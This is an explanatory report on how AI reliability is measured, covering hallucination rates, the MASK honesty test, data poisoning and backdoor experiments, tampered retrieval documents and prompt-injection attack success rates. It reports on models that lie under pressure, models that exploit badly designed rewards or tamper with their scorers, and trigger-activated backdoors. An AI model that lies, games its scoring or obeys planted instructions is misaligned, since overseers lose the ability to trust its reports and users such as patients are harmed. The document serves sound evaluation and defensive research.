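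The measured rate also depends on what counts as an error. In data IFPG collected in October 2026, 5.1% of all answers contained at least one clear factual error, and 10.9% contained a clear error or a misleading claim. Among answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate. IFPG also found that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the rate at which chatbots get elections wrong.

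Faithfulness tests also need to check that an answer addresses the user's request, because a model can be faithful by saying almost nothing. FACTS Grounding, which Google released in December 2024, has models answer questions about a supplied document and disqualifies any answer that doesn't properly address the request, even if the document supports everything in it.

Somebody also has to check the judge, which is often another language model. Suppose that 5% of a system's answers are really wrong. The judge catches 90% of these but also marks 5% of the good answers as wrong. It will report

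0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925

or 9.25%, nearly double the true rate. Testers can correct for this if they first label a sample by hand to estimate how often the judge catches errors and how often it raises false alarms:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, that is 0.0425 / 0.85, which recovers the original 5%. Simple agreement with human labellers is a poor check on a judge when errors are rare. Here, a judge that passed every answer would agree with an error-free human labeller 95% of the time but never find an error.

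### One set of answers, three rates

In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims circulating online. It counted 39 major errors in the first five months. The count shows that such errors occur, but calculating a rate requires a denominator, and there are at least three reasonable choices.

Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 85 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 3. Model B gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40.

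| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 12/100 = 12% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Questions the model tried to answer | 12/97 = 12.4% | 20/60 = 33% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 12/15 = 80% | 20/60 = 33% |

Model A looks better in the top two rows and much worse in the bottom one. Model B's middle and bottom figures are both 33% only because it abstained as often as it was right. The top row gives the chance that a question will get a wrong answer, which is useful to someone about to ask one. Someone who already has an answer needs the middle row, which gives the chance that it is wrong. The bottom row excludes the questions the model got right and shows how often it answered the rest wrongly instead of abstaining. This could be called its bluffing rate, though some wrong answers may be mistakes rather than bluffs.

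The top and bottom rows are connected:

wrong / all = (share not answered correctly) × (wrong / not answered correctly)

The hallucination rate per question is 15% × 80% = 12% for Model A and 60% × 33% = 20% for Model B. A developer can therefore lower it by making the model answer more questions correctly or decline more often.

The choice of denominator matters for real models too. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI blog post accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. OpenAI calculates the hallucination rate as the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is 26% for the newer model and 75% for the older one. As a share of the questions not answered correctly,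 the rates would be 33% and 99%. The two models were right almost equally often, so nearly all the difference between them is in how often they abstained. When the newer model did answer, it was still wrong 54% of the time.

### Why grading can reward guessing

The argument of Kalai and colleagues has two halves. The first concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. They imagine a sorting task called Is-It-Valid, in which half the statements come from the training data, assumed to be free of errors, and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task after a fashion. It classes a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above a set threshold, and as an error otherwise. They then prove that

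error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. This ratio is small for birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for every right one. δ measures how badly calibrated the model is around the threshold, and "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that it is small after pretraining. So if a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, it will also generate false ones.

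Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, even if every statement in the training data is true. The prediction applies to models straight after pretraining, and it doesn't cover a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, because such a model makes no errors.

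Shao calls hallucinations structurally inevitable, while OpenAI argues in its post that they are not, because a model can abstain. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a system that answers every question can be expected to make errors, and one that declines often enough can avoid most of them but gives users fewer answers.

The second half of the argument is about why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing is never worse. Even a randomly guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that grade this way, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench,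 a test of fixing software. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few more hallucination tests won't help much as long as the best-known leaderboards reward guessing.

The theorem supports the first half better than the second. The second half, that developers tune their models to leaderboards and so keep hallucinations going, is a claim about how companies behave, which a theorem cannot establish. It does fit how some chatbots behave. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, gave a range of models more than 22,000 prompts about public services and found that they rarely responded that they didn't know, as Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reported in February 2026. One model answered that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate.

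The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target t in the question and to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. Answering then pays on average only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. With a target of 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, with 0.75 it costs 3, and with 0.9 it costs 9. Exams with negative marking have worked on the same principle for decades. On SimpleQA, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini by 24 points to 22 under ordinary grading. If each wrong answer costs a point, it loses by −51 to −4.

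Model A scores higher than Model B at each of these targets because it has more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Its bluffing rate of 80% is a fault, but Model A is still the better choice for anyone who has to answer these hundred questions.

Researchers have begun to train models with explicit confidence targets. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) attributes earlier failures to unstable rewards and to training that stopped following the target. It reports that a corrected method lets users set how cautious a model should be and largely preserves the model's other abilities. The reward must still be designed carefully, because a model that gives wrong answers and states zero confidence in them is perfectly calibrated, since its confidence matches how often it is right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence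 calibration* (2026) found that models did exploit badly designed rewards, and that their accuracy fell most on the harder questions.

### Results on knowledge, documents and news

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The main score runs from −100 to 100, adding a point for each right answer, subtracting one for each wrong answer and giving nothing for abstentions. At launch only three models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. The company calculates its hallucination rate from the bottom row of the table above. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same month, took the lead on the main score. It answered just over half the questions correctly, more than its rivals, but its hallucination rate was 88% because it seldom abstained when it didn't have the right answer.

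Google's FACTS suite, expanded in December 2025, covers both factuality and faithfulness. It tests how well models answer from memory, with a search tool, about images and from supplied documents, then averages the four scores. Gemini 3 Pro also led on this test, with 68.8%, and no model reached 70%. A model can score high on FACTS and still have a high hallucination rate on Omniscience, because FACTS mainly rewards right answers, while the Omniscience rate covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly. The makers have since replaced these models, so the scores are more useful as examples of how the tests work than as a description of current systems.

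Tests on news and public affairs use more recent systems, but their results are hard to compare. Forum AI, a start-up, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reported in May 2026 that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The figure for Grok was nearly 52%. IFPG's figure for clear factual errors five months later was 5.1%.

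The gap between the two studies does not show that chatbots became seven times more accurate over the summer. IFPG tested a different set of products, including two of Google's search features but not Grok, and its 5.1% covers every kind of question it asked. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with the help of foreign-affairs experts. A grader that was stricter, or that marked more correct answers as wrong, could account for part of the gap. Differences within a study are more informative, because every chatbot faced the same questions and graders. In IFPG's test, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten.

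### Whether a right answer stays right

A hallucination rate averages over answers, so it may not show whether a system fails on the same few questions every day or on different ones. In October 2026, the charity Full Fact published the first results of a benchmark that tests for this, in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

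Full Fact describes the results as mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on some of the more sensitive subjects. But several stated rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere in it, and some presented old figures as current. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives examples. On 15 September DeepSeek said that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Several chatbots, when asked when England last won a major football trophy, correctly said 2025 on some days but said 2022 on others.

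Gemini made a subtler mistake about migrants who crossed the Channel in small boats. On 4 August it gave 12,210 arrivals for the first half of the year. Full Fact worked out that it had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes arrivals on 1 August. An annotator could classify this as a hallucination, a reasoning slip or a data error, depending on the labels available. The statement is false in any case, and the answer contained no warning for the reader.

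Over ten weeks of daily questions, five chatbots gave about 7,700 answers on only 22 subjects. This is good evidence of how much answers vary over time, but it reveals little about a chatbot's error rate on other subjects.

Google DeepMind tested consistency on a larger scale with questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 24 November 2026) describes 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related variants. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The researchers ran 18 models repeatedly and compared the chance of succeeding at least once with the chance of succeeding every time.

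A model can score much higher when it needs only one success in several tries than when it must succeed every time. If a model has a 90% chance of getting a question right on each try and the tries are independent, it will succeed at least once in four tries 99.99% of the time, but in all four only 66% of the time. The five best models in the exam got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, and all five reached 100% when one success per family was enough. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%. The gap between the two standards ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent.

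Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4% and Google's best model, Gemini 4 Neon, came third. Astra therefore made at least one error in about ten of the 136 families. With so few families, the margin of error on its score is four or five points, so small differences in rank mean little.

The exam can't be used to estimate how often chatbots fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers considered such a failure absurd. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text. Miscounting the mugs in a picture has little in common with inventing someone's birthday, but both are false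 statements and fit the definition of hallucination used here.

### Knowing the truth and saying something else

A model may give a false answer because it lacks the right one, or because it has the right one and says something else. Ordinary benchmarks can't distinguish these cases, and neither can TruthfulQA, an older test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that can tell them apart.

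The method compares a model's answers in two conversations. For example, a museum's press office might instruct its chatbot to protect the museum's reputation. A journalist asks whether the roof leaked last winter, and the chatbot says no. In a separate conversation, without the instruction, the tester asks the same question neutrally, several times and in different wordings, to establish what the model "believes". If it consistently says that the roof leaked, its answer to the journalist counts as a lie. If it still says that the roof didn't leak, its answer to the journalist counts as honest, even if the roof did leak. The method measures accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the facts, and honesty by comparing the answer under pressure with the neutral one.

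Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that many leading models lied readily under pressure despite scoring well on tests of truthfulness. This argument depends partly on what counts as a model's "belief". The tester observes only a stable answer in neutral conditions, and a model whose neutral answers vary between tries has no belief to compare with its answers under pressure. A stable answer is probably enough for measurement, since the tester needs only a baseline that the pressure didn't affect.

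In a 2026 study, researchers from University College London and UNESCO asked 15 models to assess common misconceptions about the climate, such as the claim that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. The article *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that accuracy didn't change when the user merely claimed to be a climatologist, a policy adviser or a sceptic, but fell by 30% to 35% over several rounds when the user went on to argue. In most cases, a first objection such as "I don't think that's right" was enough to change the answer.

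The climate result doesn't show whether the models lied in the MASK sense, because the article doesn't describe asking them again afterwards in a fresh, neutral conversation. They may have been persuaded or may have deferred. But in both studies, models were less accurate in less comfortable conversations than their answers to plain questions suggested. The users in these studies are also near the limit of what this measure covers. A stubborn visitor who sincerely doubts the chatbot is part of normal use, but someone who raises the same objections to extract a falsehood is attempting adversarial manipulation.

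### The rate with no attacker present

When nobody is attacking, a hallucination rate estimates how likely a system is to assert something false or unsupported when asked the kind of question the testers sampled, under the conditions they set. The rate depends on the system's surroundings as well as the system itself. The museum chatbot's rate could rise next month, for example, because the café changed its hours and nobody updated the website.

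The estimate doesn't apply to attacks. A rate of 1% on visitors' questions means that about one in a hundred of the questions visitors ordinarily ask gets a hallucinated answer. An attacker can search for such a question and ask it repeatedly.

Two systems can also have the same hallucination rate for different reasons. Suppose one system fails to answer 15% of questions correctly and gives a wrong answer to 80% of those, while another fails on 60% and gives a wrong answer to 20% of those. Both hallucinate on 12% of all questions, the first mainly because it rarely declines to answer and the second mainly because it knows little. If willingness to decline is related to resisting doctored documents or manipulative messages, and breadth of knowledge is less so, a researcher who correlates only the overall rate with the other two measures could miss the connection. The analysis would need to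 include two separate measures for each system: its accuracy, and how often it gives a wrong answer among the questions it didn't answer correctly.

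## How vulnerability to manipulated data is measured

Data manipulation covers deliberate changes to data before a system learns from or retrieves them, such as the saboteur's false dose in the drug leaflet. These changes can make the system give false answers even if the person who made them never prompts it.

Testers measure a system's vulnerability by comparing its behaviour with clean data and with altered data. This might take an afternoon if the altered data is a leaflet the system reads, but testers usually have to retrain the model if it is training text. Researchers therefore know a fair amount about tampering in general but very little about how particular products compare.

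### Where data manipulation begins and ends

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, classifies them partly by the stage at which they happen. It defines poisoning as interference with a model during training. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data, which may be the web text used in pretraining or the smaller datasets used in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a particular job.

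Tampering with a document in a retrieval store is a borderline case of data manipulation. Many systems look up documents when they receive a question and add them to the model's input, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Someone who edits one of those documents has altered data, but only after the model was trained. Vassilev and colleagues call this "knowledge base poisoning" and classify it as indirect prompt injection, along with attacks that hide instructions in a web page or an email. All of these attacks require control over something the system reads while in use, not over its training data.

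For measurement, it is more useful to classify altered documents by what they contain. If a leaflet states the wrong dose, comparing it with other leaflets may expose the error. But comparing sources does not stop an assistant from following a hidden instruction in a leaflet to forward patients' records. Planted false statements therefore belong with data manipulation, and planted instructions with adversarial manipulation. When a document contains both, testers have to decide which score the attack counts towards, because otherwise one successful attack will affect both scores.

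| Stage | What the attacker alters | NIST's heading | Measured as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Pretraining or fine-tuning data | Data poisoning | Data manipulation |
| Use | Facts in a document the system retrieves | Indirect prompt injection | Data manipulation |
| Use | Instructions in a document the system retrieves | Indirect prompt injection | Adversarial manipulation |
| Use | The user's own message | Direct prompting attack | Adversarial manipulation |

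"Data manipulation" can also mean that a system itself falsifies data. An assistant might log that it had checked a dose when it hadn't, or alter the program that scores its performance. This is different from being vulnerable to manipulated data. An assistant that never falsifies a record may still repeat every false dose planted in its data, and a system may learn to tamper with its scorer even when its training data is clean, if tampering raises its score. Scorer tampering needs its own tests, and it also casts doubt on any other score that the system was able to alter.

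### What an experiment reports

Researchers who run a poisoning experiment need to report how much data they altered, how much the targeted behaviour changed, and how well the system still handles everything else.

The amount of manipulated data can be given as a number of documents or as a share of the data. A share needs a stated denominator, as a hallucination rate does, because one per cent of the articles about vaccines may be a tiny fraction of one per cent of all the text in a training set.

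Researchers have to measure the change in a system's behaviour against a baseline, often a system trained on clean data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers planted public comments that favoured one of two named entities, then measured how often the trained models preferred that entity. When the comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words), the smallest model preferred it 73.9% of the time. A clean model of the same size preferred it 55.3% of the time, so the tampering raised the rate by 18.6 percentage points.

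Many experiments plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. A competent attacker wants the model to behave normally on all other inputs, so researchers report clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger on which it does. Some also report near-trigger accuracy, the same measure for inputs that contain a similar but different phrase. High accuracy in these tests means that the backdoor is well hidden, although a buyer would normally welcome it.

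*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also recorded whether each study checked that the effect persisted across tasks, and whether people or software could detect it. If two backdoors have the same initial success rate, one that disappears after a little more training is less of a threat than one that survives.

### Why the number of documents matters more than their share

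Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, an attacker would need more documents to poison larger models, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

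Souly and colleagues trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data, which gave 24 combinations, and trained each combination three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

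The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Gibberish is easy to measure with perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and p_i is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to guessing among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of text that the models wrote with and without the trigger, and treated an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

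The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size finished training with an increase of more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length to make up 0.1% of the largest model's data. Larger models learn more from each example, which may be why the attack still worked on them despite the extra clean text.

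The team repeated the test with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. That model still refused such requests when the trigger was absent.

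Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. One version faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a single number can't fully describe even how long a backdoor lasts. Souly and colleagues had only three versions and drew no firm conclusion about what makes a backdoor more durable.

Their main result is strong evidence that experimenters should report both the number and the share of altered documents. It doesn't show that 250 documents is a universal threshold, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and today's leading models are far larger than 13 billion parameters.

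### Later results on model size

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which concerns models that act through software tools, the attack success rate rose with model size from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters in every configuration, with no sign of levelling off. The researchers expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they couldn't afford to test this. They planted only backdoors that produce a fixed output, so the result may not extend to backdoors that adapt to the situation.

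In the study of planted comments, by contrast, the effect before fine-tuning was roughly the same for models of all sizes, especially when the share of poisoned data was high. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned models would conclude that size offers some protection.

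The timing of the test matters during pretraining too. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes models of four sizes trained on data containing gibberish or text in another language. The researchers measured performance on clean text every 500 training steps and found that the relation between the amount of poison and the damage changed during training.

*PoisonForge* (2026) introduces a benchmark and uses it to test 12 open-weight models with 1% of their fine-tuning data poisoned. The attack's design, including output length and how often the planted content appeared in the output, predicted its success better than model size did.

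These studies used different attacks and measured them at different points in training, so their results don't directly contradict one another. But they make it doubtful that a model has one general level of vulnerability to altered data. If it doesn't, there is even less reason to expect this vulnerability and hallucination to be one construct.

### When benchmarks miss the damage

An attacker who spreads false information doesn't need a trigger. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Daniel Alber and colleagues planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a public training set that includes material from the medical database PubMed. According to the technology site TechSpot, they used GPT-3.5 to write convincing falsehoods and replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of three topics. The resulting models gave more false answers about that topic and produced more harmful content on unrelated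 medical subjects.

Alber and colleagues then reduced the poisoned share to 0.001%, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, which took about 2,000 articles. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. TechSpot reported that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information even at this level. If the clean model also made mistakes, the poison can't account for all of these errors, so the 4.8% increase is more informative.

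The corrupted models' scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that discusses the study. In *PoisonForge*, 11 of the 12 models had attack success rates above 70% in their most susceptible configuration, but scores on standard benchmarks fell by at most one percentage point.

A benchmark's overall score can miss targeted tampering. Suppose one benchmark question in a thousand concerns the targeted topic, and the tampering spoils 70% of the answers to such questions. The overall score falls by 0.07 percentage points. Nobody would notice, because a model that scores 80% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. A backdoor may not lower the score at all, because the benchmark is unlikely to contain the trigger.

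A good benchmark score is therefore not proof that a model's training data were clean. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a framework for clinical use, likewise concludes that benchmark performance alone can't be a primary safety signal. It recommends testing specifically for misinformation and comparing answers with biomedical knowledge bases.

Alber and colleagues tried such a comparison and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The method works without information about how a falsehood got into the model, so it can't distinguish a planted falsehood from an ordinary hallucination. A hospital could therefore use it to protect patients, but not to measure data manipulation separately.

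### Tampering with retrieved documents

Manipulation of retrieved documents is much easier to test than manipulation of training data, because a tester can replace a document, ask the same questions again and restore the original without retraining the model. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, cites an experiment called PoisonedRAG in which planting five documents for each targeted question gave the attack a success rate above 90%.

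If the attack relies on one planted document, its success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(repeated | retrieved)

If the museum chatbot's search tool finds the doctored events page for 90% of questions about admission, and the model then repeats the false free-entry day in 80% of those cases, the attack succeeds for 72% of questions. If the museum improved the search tool so that it found the page for only 45% of questions, the success rate would fall to 36%, even though the model had not changed.

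The score therefore describes a model together with its search tool and its collection of documents. A hospital that uses the same model with a locked collection of approved leaflets could get a very different result. The hospital would also need to subtract the wrong answers the system gives when nobody has tampered with the documents.

### Why products rarely have a poisoning score

A model's vulnerability to altered data can mean how much the model would change if somebody altered its training data, which could be called susceptibility, or whether somebody has already altered that data, which is contamination. A highly susceptible model may have clean data, and a backdoor may be present even in a fairly resistant model.

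To measure how susceptible models are to poisoned pretraining data, researchers usually train a model on altered data, and often a second one on clean data for comparison. Souly and colleagues could compare each poisoned model's output with and without the trigger, but they still had to train the models in their main experiment from scratch. Doing so would be extremely expensive for a leading commercial model. Smaller models may not be a reliable substitute, because results conflict on how model size affects susceptibility.

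Fine-tuning is cheaper, and *PoisonForge* shows that researchers can compare a dozen models this way. Some companies also let customers fine-tune their models over the internet, which is how Souly and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Such a test measures how a model responds to poison the testers added, but it provides no information about the data the company used.

The result also depends on the assumed attacker. Someone who can edit a few public web pages poses a different threat from a contractor who writes fine-tuning examples. One company may also filter and deduplicate its data more thoroughly than another. A test that adds poisoned data after filtering would miss this difference, even though it may matter more than any property of the model.

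Vulnerability scores can correlate with hallucination scores across models only if the models' scores differ. In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, attacks with 250 poisoned documents succeeded on models of every size, while attacks with 100 failed on all of them. If testers recorded only success or failure at 250, every model would get the same score, and the correlation with hallucination would be undefined. They would have to vary the number of poisoned documents and record the smallest number that worked on each model.

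### What provenance records and audits can show

Evidence about contamination has to come from the data, which outsiders can seldom access. Vassilev and colleagues point out that few developers of large models publish key details of their data sources. Often no single organisation controls all of the data, and many datasets are lists of links to other people's servers, where the content may later change.

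A publisher can guard against such changes with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file. A developer who downloads the file recomputes the code and compares it with the publisher's. If the codes match, the file is almost certainly the one the publisher hashed, though it may have contained a planted falsehood from the start.

A provenance record lists where data came from and who has changed them since. It could help a hospital trace a wrong dose to the person who entered it, or identify which models used a compromised source. But authentic data aren't necessarily accurate. A genuine leaflet that recommends an outdated dose would have a perfect provenance record.

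An auditor could read the data instead, but a few hundred documents are hard to find. The largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues learned from 260 billion tokens. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, that would be 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. An auditor who read 10,000 documents chosen at random would have this chance of seeing at least one:

1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

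The chance is about 1%, even if she recognised every poisoned document on sight. Software can search the whole collection, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that poisoned documents may be very hard to detect in a large body of text. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, calls comprehensive screening by experts impractical and prohibitively expensive.

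Auditors may also be unable to find the problem by inspecting the finished model. Programmers can often read open-source software line by line, but they can't read a model's billions of numerical parameters that way. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work on backdoors that no test could detect, though it isn't clear whether anyone could plant one in practice.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
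|---|---|---|
| Ordinary benchmark | How well the system answers those questions | Whether anyone altered its data |
| Cryptographic hash | That a file hasn't changed since its publisher processed it | Whether the original file was sound |
| Provenance record | Where data came from and who handled them | Whether the record is complete and the data are true |
| Audit of a random sample | Whether contamination is widespread | Whether the data contain a few hundred poisoned documents |
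| Controlled poisoning test | How much a stated amount of poison changes a model | Whether the developer's own data contain poison |

A buyer who wants assurance about training data should ask for hashes and provenance records as well as test results. The hashes and records are evidence of how carefully a developer handles data. To turn them into a score for the model, someone would have to decide how much weight to give each one.

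### Poisoning tests in trustworthiness suites

The major trustworthiness suites largely leave out poisoned training data. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran one of the broadest, *aiXamine*, on more than 120 language models. Its 46 tests fall under nine headings, including hallucination, adversarial robustness, jailbreak robustness and privacy, but none of the headings is for poisoned data. Deniz and colleagues derived the headings from four earlier frameworks, HELM, TrustLLM, DecodingTrust and TrustEval. They designed aiXamine to test models from the outside, by sending questions and scoring the answers, which rules out retraining.

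TrustLLM tests truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. DecodingTrust comes closer to measuring vulnerability to manipulated data, because one of its tests puts worked examples with a planted backdoor in the prompt. This test changes the model's input, not what the model learned in training.

Some suites test how a model handles supplied documents. Two of the hallucination tests in aiXamine, Vectara and FaithEval, check whether answers stay faithful to a given text. They can't replace a tampering test, because a model that repeats a falsehood planted in the text is still faithful to it.

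Researchers have built separate benchmarks for poisoning, including *PoisonForge*. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) cites three others, BackdoorLLM and ELBA-Bench, which cover backdoors, and SafeRAG, which covers the security of retrieval systems. But Vassilev and colleagues complain that results on defences against poisoning are routinely impossible to compare because papers use different assumptions and methods.

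A researcher who wants to correlate the three components across many models will therefore find many hallucination scores but no standard poisoning score. She could test tampered retrieval documents instead, since that requires no retraining. But any correlation with resistance to hostile inputs might then arise partly because both tests put an attacker's text in the model's input, and it would provide little evidence about poisoned training data.

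## How resistance to adversarial manipulation is measured

Hostile inputs are much easier to test than poisoned training data because a tester can send a finished model thousands of hostile messages without retraining it. Results therefore exist for many leading models, but they are hard to compare, partly because "robustness" refers to several different abilities and partly because an attack's success rate depends on who is attacking and how many attempts they get.

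### Stability, refusal and hidden instructions

Stability means giving the same answer when the wording of a question changes but its meaning doesn't. To measure it, a tester writes several versions of each question and counts the questions on which the answer stays the same. Suppose she asks the museum's chatbot 100 questions in five wordings each. It gets all five versions right for 80 questions, all five wrong in the same way for 10, and some right and some wrong for the other 10. The chatbot is stable on 90 questions but reliably right on only 80, so she needs to report accuracy as well as stability. Stability matters even without an attacker, because ordinary visitors also word the same question differently.

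To measure refusal under pressure, testers collect requests that a model shouldn't fulfil, such as requests for help with building a weapon. They check that the model refuses these requests on their own, then combine them with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past its safeguards, and count how often it complies. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so testers should also check that it answers harmless questions.

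Resistance to hidden instructions matters most for agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. NIST calls indirect prompt injection against agents "agent hijacking". For example, a nurse might ask the hospital's assistant to summarise her inbox when one email contains an instruction to forward patients' records. Testers count how often the assistant carries out the planted instruction. The nurse is the victim, unlike the user in a jailbreak, who is usually the attacker.

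A model could be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at resisting planted instructions. To refuse a harmful request, it has to detect the harm. A planted instruction may be for a normal task, such as forwarding an email, so the model has to detect that the instruction came from a document and not from the user. Deniz and colleagues sensibly put adversarial robustness and jailbreak robustness under separate headings in aiXamine. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, lists studies of misleading prompts and adversarial prompts together, but records whether each one mimics real use.

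### What an attack success rate has to specify

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the attack success rate as the standard metric in red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates usually give the share of goals the attacker achieved, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. If a tester tries ten jailbreaks on each of 100 harmful requests and gets 40 successes spread over 25 requests, she succeeds in 4% of attempts but achieves 25% of goals.

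A reader needs five more facts to interpret the number:

- the attacker's skill, tools and knowledge of the system
- how many attempts the attacker gets at each target
- which harmful requests or planted instructions make up the target set
- who or what judges success, and how often the judge is wrong
- whether the company's filters around the model were switched on

Companies don't report these facts in a common format. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compares what four of them had disclosed about hidden instructions by mid-2026.

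| Company and model | Tests for hidden instructions | Attempts reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browsing | 1, 10 and 100 on one benchmark; 1 and 200 for coding and computer use |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connections to other services, using known attacks | A single score |
| Google, Gemini 3.x | None published | None |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks | No breakdown by number of attempts |

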